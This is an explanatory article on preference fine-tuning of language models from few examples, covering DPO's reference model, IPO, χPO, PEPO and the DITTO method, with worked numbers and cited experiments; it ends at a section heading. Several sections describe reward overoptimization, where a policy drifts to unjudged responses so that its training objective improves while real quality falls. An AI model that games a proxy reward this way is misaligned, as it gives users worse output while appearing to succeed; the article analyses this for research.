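# Overfitting and the Choice of Reference Model When Fine-Tuning Language Models on Few Preference Examples

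## What is preference fine-tuning, and what does the reference model do?

Preference fine-tuning adapts a language model after its main training. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. AI companies use it to make chatbots helpful and polite for everybody. Researchers have also tried it for much narrower purposes, such as making a model write emails as one particular person would, or answer in line with the tastes of a small community. These narrower uses may have only a handful of examples. A model with billions of adjustable weights can easily overfit so few examples, meaning that it fits them in ways that do not carry over to new prompts.

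Most methods of this kind also use a reference model, a second model whose weights stay fixed during training. They use its probabilities as the baseline for measuring those of the model being trained.

### Policies, demonstrations and preference pairs

A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Because these products are tiny, researchers usually work with their natural logarithms. For example, a response of forty tokens, each with a probability of about 0.37, has a log-probability of about −40.

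The simplest way to adapt a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of demonstrations, responses that a person has written or edited to show what they want. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, gives the example of a student who wants help replying to a professor about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous draft with an apology and a new deadline. A preference pair adds a rejected response, here the advice to say you were busy and let the professor deal with it. Preference methods move the policy away from the rejected response, which SFT does not use.

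To turn such choices into something a computer can optimise, the usual assumption is that each response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is in the eyes of the person choosing. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, then gives the probability that the person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probability.

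The model assumes that preferences are consistent, and pooled data can break this assumption. Zeng and colleagues construct an example in which three people each rank three answers consistently, but their combined votes form a cycle, with each answer beating the next by two to one. A single person's preferences are less likely to have this problem, which is one small advantage of fine-tuning for one person.

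### From a reward to a loss

The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model on preference pairs, and then train the policy to produce responses that score well on it. The second stage needs a brake, because a policy in pursuit of reward alone can wander into text on which the reward model is wrong. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

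maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the policy and the reference agree exactly. The weight beta (β) sets how strongly the KL term pulls the policy towards the reference. Some papers call this weight alpha or lambda.

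Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the exact solution of this objective to get rid of the separate reward model. To find the solution, take one prompt and put everything inside a single average over responses from π:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation and leaves the best policy where it was:

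average of [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

average of log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) ] )

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, if that expression summed to one over all possible responses. It does not, so call its sum Z(x) and divide by it. The result is a proper distribution:

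π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, so training the policy does not change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_opt.

The best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its relative probability by about 2.7 when beta is 0.1 and by about 1.11 when beta is 1. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

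Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term cancels because it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward between responses. The remaining term, β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), is the implicit reward. Any policy defines an implicit reward relative to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, as long as the reference gives every response some probability, an implicit reward can express any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can.

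Now put the implicit reward of the policy in training into the Bradley-Terry formula, and ask for the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. That is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · margin )

margin = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

The margin is the increase in the preferred response's log-probability from the reference model to the policy, minus the same increase for the rejected response.

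### One pair worked through

Suppose the preferred response is an email in a person's own words and the rejected one is a stock chatbot reply. Some way into training, the log-probabilities might look like this:

| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −40 | −38 |
| Policy | −37 | −41 |
| Change | +3 | −3 |

The margin is 3 − (−3) = 6. With beta at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the person's email has an implicit reward 0.6 higher than the stock reply's. The logistic function turns 0.6 into a probability of about 0.65, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.44. If the policy began as a copy of the reference, its margin was 0 at the start and its loss was log 2, or about 0.69.

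Each update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, in proportion to σ(−β · margin), so the push weakens as the margin grows. The factor starts at 0.5, falls to 0.35 at a margin of 6, and would be below 0.05 at a margin of 30, though it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

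The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, not on how likely the pair is overall. A policy that gave −45 and −49 would have the same margin of 6 and the same loss of 0.44, although it had made the person's own email less likely than before.

### The three jobs of the reference

Although the reference model enters the loss as just two subtracted numbers, it can set the zero point of the implicit reward, limit how far the policy drifts, and supply responses for the comparisons.

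A response has an implicit reward of zero when the policy and the reference give it the same probability, so only changes from the reference count. In the example, the reference made the stock reply about seven times as likely as the person's email, but this initial difference does not enter the loss. If the current policy then replaces the reference, the margin drops from 6 to 0 and the loss rises back to 0.69, even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Further training then pushes the margin up again on the same pair.

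Because the margin is measured relative to the reference model, it can be positive even when the policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured the difference on a model built on Mistral 7B. After DPO with a beta of 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, while the policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, about the same as chance.

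People usually think of the reference model as a limit on how far the policy can drift. Rafailov and colleagues say this limit keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The right tightness has to be found by experiment. Liu and colleagues trained with several values of beta on about 64,000 pairs and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Their Mistral model scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 at a beta of 0.1, 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate output at 0.005. Lowering beta, which loosens the limit, therefore helped up to a point and then abruptly hurt, and that point differed between the models. Someone with seven demonstrations has very little data to spare for finding it.

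The limit is also weaker in DPO than the derivation suggests. The derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty, but the final loss has no separate KL term and depends only on the responses in the data. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers. The reference splits its probability evenly between the first two and gives the third none, and the only preference pair favours the first over the second. The original objective, with a reward learned from that pair, moves all the probability to the first answer. But the DPO loss is equally low for a policy that gives the second answer no probability and puts most of it on the third, which nobody has judged and the reference would never produce. They conclude that DPO is unsuitable where the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. The toy case exaggerates the problem, because a real model never gives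 an answer a probability of exactly zero and training starts from a sensible policy. Still, anyone with only a handful of examples will have poor coverage.

Only some methods use the reference model to generate responses. In the original DPO recipe, the reference generates two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. If the pairs come from some other model, as they do in most public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the preferred responses and use the resulting model as the reference, so that its outputs are closer to the data. Personal data often contain only preferred responses, since people keep the emails they sent but not the bad drafts, so the rejected responses have to be generated. In its first experiments, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the user's real text as the preferred response and a random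 sample from the base model as the rejected one.

Whether to update the reference model and which model's responses to compare are separate decisions. SPIN, a form of self-play fine-tuning from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), uses the previous round's model as both the reference and the source of the rejected responses, so a single update changes both. DITTO, from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), keeps one fixed reference and samples from the policy as it changes.

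Keeping two models takes a lot of memory and storage, especially if every user has their own fine-tuned model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce both by freezing the original weights and training only a pair of small matrices beside each large one. The product of each pair is added to the large matrix as a correction. One person's adapter is a small file, and switching it off recovers the original model, which can serve as the reference. Shaikh and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, after trying full fine-tuning for a handful of authors and finding no significant difference.

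### How few is few?

A single person usually has only a few examples to offer. Shaikh and colleagues say that fine-tuning usually requires around a thousand examples, and that a good estimate of reward requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. People won't provide that many just to get better email drafts. In their user study, 16 people each supplied four demonstrations, two for each of two email tasks. Their benchmark used seven training texts from each of 20 authors.

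Paying people still yields few examples from each person. PRISM, one of the larger efforts to record individual preferences, collected 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries, or about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained models on these data and brought back 530 of the participants two years later to judge the results blind. People preferred the fine-tuned models both to a generic model and to one that had a description of them in its prompt. But a model with a learned component for each person did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's preferences together. Five conversations may be too few to learn a person's preferences, at least with that method, or people's tastes in chatbot answers may differ less than the case for personalisation assumes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

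Small communities and specialised tasks face a related difficulty. The cost of labelling grows with the number of pairs, and using another language model to label them substitutes that model's preferences for the community's. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) found signs of this problem in models' internal activations. On the PRISM data, a pretrained model's activations differed on average between responses people had chosen and responses they had rejected. After standard alignment training, the difference in the same model was smaller or absent. Their experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the largest systems. To address the labelling problem, they collect up to 500 labelled pairs, train a simple classifier on the activations, and use it to label tens of thousands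 more.

In other papers, a "small" dataset can be far larger than any of these. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word "small" for a set of 1,871 responses that automatic evaluators picked from 54,236 candidates. Chen and colleagues stress that SPIN needs "only" 50,000 examples, a quarter of the dataset they drew on.

| Work | One example is | Number |
|---|---|---|
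| Shaikh and colleagues, user study | an email the participant wrote or edited | 4 per person |
| Shaikh and colleagues, benchmark | a text by the author | 7 per author |
| Kirk and colleagues | a conversation with rated responses | about 5 per person |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | a labelled preference pair | up to 500 |
| Yao and colleagues | a response that passed automatic filtering | 1,871 |
| Chen and colleagues | a prompt with a response to imitate | 50,000 |
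| Liu and colleagues | a pair scored by GPT-4 | about 64,000 |

These figures measure different things. Yao and colleagues could generate more candidates whenever they liked, and their set is small because they discarded most of them. In the user study, the person was asked for only four emails. The number of preference pairs is also a poor measure of scarcity, because a model can generate any number of rejected responses. Four demonstrations can become hundreds of pairs, but the preferred response in every pair will be one of the same four emails.

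## What goes wrong when there are only a few examples?

A policy trained on only a few examples can overfit, overoptimize or forget. These problems often occur together, but each needs its own test.

Overfitting becomes visible when the model responds to new prompts from the same task. For example, if one of a person's four emails apologises to a professor for a late assignment, an overfitted policy might apologise to everyone it writes to, including a landlord. Developers usually check for overfitting by holding back some of the examples and watching whether the loss on them rises while the training loss keeps falling. With only four emails, holding back even one removes a quarter of the training data.

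Overoptimization occurs when real quality falls as the policy moves further from the reference, while the training objective still improves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for RLHF by using one reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, optimised against the second and tracked the score from the first. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting by its cause, which is that the data do not cover all possible responses, so the policy can drift to ones whose quality nobody has measured.

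Held-out loss can fail to reveal this drift because the held-out pairs have the same gaps as the training pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that stopping DPO at its lowest held-out loss did not select the best available checkpoint (a saved version of the policy).

Forgetting is the loss of skills unrelated to the examples, such as arithmetic in a model trained on emails. Only tests on other tasks reveal it, and a later section reports the tests Shaikh and colleagues ran for DITTO.

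### A loss with no lowest point

One source of overfitting is visible in the DPO loss itself. On a single pair, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. It depends on beta times the margin, or the scaled margin:

| Scaled margin | Margin when beta is 0.1 | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 80 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

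No finite margin minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up. The push weakens as the margin grows, but this offers less protection than the table suggests. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so even a weak push can keep moving the weights. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, the other pairs counter this movement by pulling the weights in other directions, but with only seven demonstrations there is much less to counter it.

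Very large margins also have to come from the rejected response. In the earlier example, the person's email had a log-probability of −40 under the reference. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the email can add at most 40 to the margin, or 4 after scaling by a beta of 0.1, even if the policy gives it a probability of 1. Any further increase has to come from making the rejected response less likely, and there is no limit to how unlikely it can become.

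### Why a larger beta may not help

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that raising beta, the weight on the KL term, no longer holds the policy closer to the reference when preferences look deterministic, meaning that one response wins every comparison with another. The Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to produce a probability of 100%. The best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of the two responses' probabilities by exp(reward difference / β). An infinite difference divided by any beta is still infinite, so the losing response ends up with a probability of zero.

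Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues take a case in which people prefer one response 80% of the time. With many comparisons of the same two responses, about a fifth would go the other way, and the loss would reach its minimum at a scaled margin of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With only three comparisons, the chance that all of them favour the preferred response is 51%. A single comparison always looks unanimous, and preference datasets rarely repeat a pair.

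Data built from demonstrations are an extreme case, because the demonstration wins every comparison by construction. In a toy experiment with three possible responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained on three preferences in which one response beat both others. DPO moved all the probability to that response at every beta they tried. The equivalent for an email assistant would be a policy that repeats the demonstration word for word.

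Beta still matters in practice, because training normally stops long before this limit. The push falls to 0.018 at a margin of 40 when beta is 0.1, but at a margin of only 4 when beta is 1. A larger beta slows the policy as it moves away from the reference model, but does not set a point where it must stop.

The older RLHF recipe provides some accidental protection against overfitting. Developers regularise its separate reward model, so the rewards stay finite even when the preference data are unanimous, and the KL term still partly restrains the model from moving away from the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. Developers can still stop DPO training early, and some methods update the reference model during training, which a later section examines.

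### IPO and its limits

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target:

loss = ( margin − 1/(2β) )²

When beta is 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. The email pair in the earlier example had a margin of 6, so IPO would reduce it, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. IPO also makes the end point of training depend on beta again. If the reference makes two responses equally likely and one always wins, DPO eventually gives the winner a probability of 100% for any beta. IPO gives it 99% when beta is 0.1, 62% when beta is 1 and 51% when beta is 10.

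IPO controls only the gap in log-probability between the two responses in each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO does not keep the probability of either response close to its value under the reference model. Both responses could become a thousand times less likely without changing the IPO loss.

In one test on a language model, IPO did not stop the overfitting. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented POPri, a method that trains Llama 3 8B to write text resembling private documents that never leave their owners' devices. In each round, the model wrote ten responses to each of 1,800 prompts. The devices scored the responses by their similarity to the private documents, and DPO trained the model to prefer the best response to the fifth-best.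 The generated text spread out until it roughly matched the real documents. The match was closest in round 7, after which the text began to cluster again, probably because of overfitting.

Hou and colleagues then tried IPO in place of DPO. A small model trained on text from the DPO model correctly predicted 68.6% of next tokens in real documents, compared with 67.1% for one trained on text from the IPO model. This is only weak evidence about training on a handful of examples, since every round supplied 1,800 new pairs. It fits the objection that IPO limits only the margin within each pair, because a model's output can become less varied overall while every margin stays near its target.

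### A growing margin and a shrinking probability

As the email example showed, the margin can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. The lost probability then goes to other responses. Suppose that training changes the probabilities for one prompt as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rejected response | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| All other responses | 0.80 | 0.95 |

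After training, the preferred response is half as likely and the rejected one is 200 times less likely. If the reference is the policy before training, the margin has grown from 0 to log(100), or about 4.6. With beta at 0.1, the DPO loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the policy writes the preferred response less often and the share of responses that appear nowhere in the data has risen from 80% to 95%.

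Training on one pair can make the preferred response less likely because a language model uses the same weights for every response. For example, two emails to the same professor probably share a greeting and much of their vocabulary, so an update that makes the rejected email less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. If a separate adjustable number controlled each response, training on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely.

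In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the effect with a single preference pair. They used a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. After SFT on the preferred sequence, they trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC, a similar method with a different loss function. Under all three methods, both sequences in the pair became less likely, and some sequences that were not in the training data gained a substantial share of the probability.

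A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always a bad sign. If the reference model has already been trained with SFT on the preferred responses, those responses resemble its samples. The average of log(π / π_ref) over the reference's samples equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Moving the policy away from the reference therefore tends to lower the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

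In their larger experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first as this average fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further. Whether the fall is harmful depends on where the lost probability goes. If it goes to other emails in the person's style, the policy has learned something useful, but the DPO loss is the same if it goes to nonsense.

### How quality rises and then falls

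In the larger experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same three methods at seven values of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The share of comparisons that the models won first rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the reference grew.

When beta allowed a large KL divergence, the models performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse over the rest of that pass. No training example had repeated by then, so memorising repeated examples cannot explain the decline.

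The curve followed a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted to the results. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a hump is stronger than the evidence for this formula.

The smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO did better here than in the POPri test. It kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same beta, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. For DPO, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were poor predictors of which models wrote better summaries.

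Pythia dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards, but Barla and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2026 with four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Under DPO, the models' win rates rose for the first few passes over the training data and then dropped sharply. These base models are from 2023 and 2024, so it is still unclear whether the newest systems show the same pattern.

With ten examples, it is hard to find the checkpoint with the best output. Someone has to judge the output of several checkpoints on new prompts, which may well take more judgments than there were training examples.

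### Responses that the data never compare

Coverage means how well the responses in the data represent those the policy might produce. The DPO loss cannot rank responses that never appear in a comparison, as the toy case from Zeng and colleagues showed. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows that IPO has the same weakness. For example, suppose the reference makes three responses equally likely, and the data compare only the first two, with the first always winning. When beta is 0.5, IPO has a target margin of 1, so the first response should be about 2.7 times as likely as the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% meets this target, and so does a policy that gives them 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%.

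In practice, the effect on the third response depends on the model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that, in an idealised setting, DPO leaves the probability of an uncompared response unchanged. Unseen sequences gained probability in the single-pair experiment because of the side effects of shared weights, which the theorem ignores. In both cases, the loss gives no direct reason to raise the probability of a good response that nobody has compared, or to lower that of a bad one.

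### Guarantees when coverage is poor

Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient:

C = average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), over responses drawn from π

This assumes that the reference generated the responses in the data. C compares how often a policy π gives its responses with how often the reference gives them, and it equals 1 when the two policies are identical. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference's drafts sounds like a particular person. A policy that produces only those drafts, in the same relative proportions as the reference, has a C of 1,000.

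Under single-policy concentrability, the amount of data a method needs depends only on the C of the policy it is trying to match. Such a method can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. A guarantee based on all-policy concentrability is weaker, because it depends on the largest C of any policy the model could become. DPO has only this weaker guarantee, so a poorly covered policy can spoil the result even when the data cover a good one.

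Methods with the stronger guarantee are usually pessimistic, meaning they mark down responses that the data provide little information about. Huang and colleagues do this with chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), a small change to DPO. DPO uses log z, where z = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). χPO uses z + log z instead and caps the resulting difference between the two responses. The added z hardly matters when a response has become less likely, but dominates when it has become much more likely. A large increase in probability then corresponds to a very large implicit reward, so justifying one takes much stronger evidence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and beta at 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under χPO's penalty the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constant factors.

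Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case that their formulas can settle at exactly ten comparisons. Half of the reference's responses are passable, with a reward of 0.5. Two rare kinds of response make up 5% each. One of them is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, with a reward of 0, but the data have to show which is which. The remaining 40% are also worthless. About one time in eight, ten comparisons will include neither of the rare kinds, and the fitted reward may then favour the wrong one. If it does, and beta is 0.1, the results are:

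| | Passable responses | Worthless rare kind | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

DPO puts nearly all the probability on responses that never appeared in the data, and makes the passable responses, which did appear, much rarer. A larger beta would reduce this error but also keep the policy closer to the reference model when the fitted reward is right. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of this case, no beta balances these two effects well for DPO.

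Several groups proposed a simpler change in 2024, which is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − w · log π(y⁺ | x)

The weight w sets how strongly the new term raises the probability of the preferred response. In the example where that probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05, the DPO loss improved by 0.20, but the SFT term would worsen by 0.69 times w, so the change would make the total loss worse for any w above about 0.3.

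The proofs for this method require that any mixture of two policies the model can represent is also one it can represent. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the single-policy guarantee fails without it. Scarce data create another problem, because the SFT term is lowest when the policy gives each preferred response a probability of 1. With seven emails, the term can therefore counter the drift to unseen responses by encouraging memorisation.

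Barla and colleagues take a different approach to pessimism with PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization). They split the preference pairs into separate parts and train one LoRA adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. They score a possible response by the lowest probability any of the models gives it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale. A response is therefore likely only if all the models make it likely. Applying this rule to whole responses is slow, so their main experiments use an approximate version at each token.

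PEPO's guarantee also depends on single-policy concentrability. Unlike the guarantees for χPO and DPO with SFT, it does not require knowing which model wrote the responses in the data. The proof is limited because it treats every possible response as a separate item and does not account for what a model can infer from one response about another.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, PEPO's answers beat those of the starting model 76% of the time, against 71% for χPO and 70% for DPO with SFT. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%. The training responses came from a mixture of models, including GPT-4, so the conditions required for the other methods' guarantees did not hold. Two or three adapters were enough. Using more made the results worse on two of the models, because each adapter had less data to learn from.

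### What the guarantees give at ten examples

The theorem for χPO limits how far the trained policy's average reward can fall short of a target policy's. With a well-chosen beta and leaving out a constant factor, the limit is

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(K/δ) / n )

R is the highest possible reward, V is the range of the implicit rewards, K is the number of policies the model could become, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and n is the number of pairs. The theorem assumes that R is at least 1 and V is at least R.

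In the easiest case, R and V both equal 1, there are only two candidate policies, the chance of failure is 10%, and C is 1, which means that the target is the reference itself. With ten pairs, the formula limits the shortfall to about 4. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can fall short by more than 1, and a limit of 4 adds no information. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 16,000 pairs. If the target were instead the style found in one of every thousand drafts, it would take 16 million.

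PEPO's theorem cannot apply to a dataset this small. It requires at least 3.5 · log( X · A² / δ ) adapters, where X is the number of possible prompts, A is the number of possible responses and δ is the chance of failure. One prompt, two responses and a 10% chance of failure would require 13 adapters, but ten examples cannot be split into 13 parts. Barla and colleagues got good results with far fewer adapters than the theorem requires, so the method may still work when the theorem does not apply. But splitting seven demonstrations between two adapters would leave one with three emails and the other with four. Generating more rejected responses would not solve this, because adapters that share the same emails can make the same mistakes.

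Both theorems assume that the two responses in a pair come from the same source and that a judge then chooses between them. Demonstration data also break this assumption, because the preferred response comes from the person, the rejected one comes from a model, and nobody compares them.

These calculations give worst-case limits, so training on ten examples may still work. The theorems also ignore how much a pretrained model already knows about emails. The role of C suggests that making a style more common should be safer and need less data when the reference model already produces that style fairly often than when it almost never does.

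More feedback would also help, especially on the responses the policy produces as it changes. Huang and colleagues note that methods that collect such feedback during training overoptimize less, but that collecting it is often too expensive. A person who has written only four emails as demonstrations is unlikely to want to judge hundreds of drafts, so any further comparisons have to come from those demonstrations.

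## How can a few demonstrations become many comparisons?

DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) builds comparisons from the model's own samples. Shaikh and colleagues assume that a person's demonstration is better than anything the model writes for the same prompt, so pairing it with each sample gives a new preference pair that nobody has to judge. They also assume that the model improves during training, so they rank its later samples above its earlier ones.

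### The algorithm

A run begins with brief SFT on the demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues stop SFT when the training loss on a batch approaches 1.00, so that the model doesn't completely fit the demonstrations before DPO starts. If this loss is the usual average per token, the model then gives a typical demonstration token a probability of about 0.37. The resulting policy is the first checkpoint.

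The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Sample ten responses from the current policy to each demonstration's prompt, and store them with the samples from earlier checkpoints.
2. Draw a batch of preference pairs from the ranking "demonstrations over latest checkpoint over earlier checkpoints".
3. Update the policy on that batch with DPO. After ten updates, go back to step 1.

Each batch mixes three kinds of pair:

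| Pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | demonstration | sample from the latest checkpoint | 70% |
| Replay | demonstration | sample from an earlier checkpoint | 20% |
| Inter-model | sample from a later checkpoint | sample from an earlier checkpoint | 10% |

Online pairs discourage whatever the policy is currently getting wrong. Suppose the model at first opens every email with "I hope this finds you well." After some training, this opening becomes rare in new samples, so the online pairs stop discouraging it. Replay pairs keep the old samples in use, which makes it harder for the opening to return. The term "replay" comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent often trains on stored experience as well as new.

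In online and replay pairs, the demonstration is always the preferred response. Together, these pairs lower the probability of everything except the demonstrations, which Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge may cause overfitting when there are few demonstrations. They propose inter-model pairs as a remedy. These pairs lower the probability of early samples more than late ones, so the implicit reward rises gradually from the first checkpoint to the demonstrations instead of jumping only at the demonstrations.

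Shaikh and colleagues chose the 70/20/10 split by trying three mixtures, along with other settings, on one random author from each of their two datasets. They then used the best settings for the other authors. The theory doesn't favour any particular mixture.

### Which model is the reference?

The reference stays fixed throughout DPO, but it is unclear whether it is the original model or the model after brief SFT. Shaikh and colleagues write that they "do not update the reference model" from the SFT policy, which could mean that they keep the SFT policy as the reference or that they never replace the original model with it.

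Their notation suggests that the reference is the original model. They introduce π_ref as the base model, and their pseudocode runs SFT on π_ref to get the first checkpoint. *SePPO* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on image generators, also describes DITTO's reference as the initial model, but "initial" has the same ambiguity.

The choice of reference model could matter a good deal. Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of a forty-token email from −60 to −40, and that of a typical sample by 4. If the reference is the SFT model, the margin starts at 0 and the push at 0.5. If the reference is the original model, the margin starts at 16, which DITTO's beta of 0.05 scales to 0.8, and the push starts at 0.31. For a text ten times as long, with the same change per token, the scaled margin would start at 8 and the push at only 0.0003.

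With these invented but plausible numbers, DPO would add little on long texts if the original model were the reference, because SFT would already have produced most of the margin. The SFT model would then be the more natural reference, even though the notation suggests the original model. Anyone reproducing the method should test both references.

### Counting the pairs in one run

In the benchmark, each author supplies seven demonstrations. The policy trains for 40 DPO steps and draws new samples every ten steps, which makes four rounds of sampling:

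7 demonstrations × 10 samples × 4 rounds = 280 samples

Each sample can lose to the demonstration for its prompt, which gives 280 possible pairs. Samples from different rounds can also form pairs if they answer the same prompt. Four rounds can be paired in six ways, and each combination gives 10 × 10 pairs per prompt:

7 prompts × 6 combinations × 100 = 4,200 possible inter-model pairs

A run of 40 steps, with about 24 pairs per batch, uses about 960 pairs in total. The first round can't contain replay or inter-model pairs, because no earlier checkpoint exists. If online pairs take their place, the run uses about 744 online, 144 replay and 72 inter-model pairs. On average, it uses each possible demonstration pair about three times, but it uses fewer than 2% of the possible inter-model pairs.

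If the draws are also spread evenly over the available checkpoints, the samples from each round have the following record:

| Samples from | Losses to demonstrations | Losses to later checkpoints | Wins over earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 328 | 52 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 208 | 16 | 36 |
| Round 3 | 184 | 4 | 24 |
| Round 4 | 168 | 0 | 12 |

Early samples lose more often than late ones, as Shaikh and colleagues intended, but most of this difference comes from the extra online pairs in the first round and from replay. Even samples from the last round lose 14 times for every win, so inter-model pairs can only slightly reduce the pressure against everything the model writes. The counts are a rough guide to the pairs' influence, because DPO gives more weight to pairs with a small margin, and two samples from similar checkpoints probably have a smaller margin than a sample and a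 demonstration.

### Seven texts that keep winning

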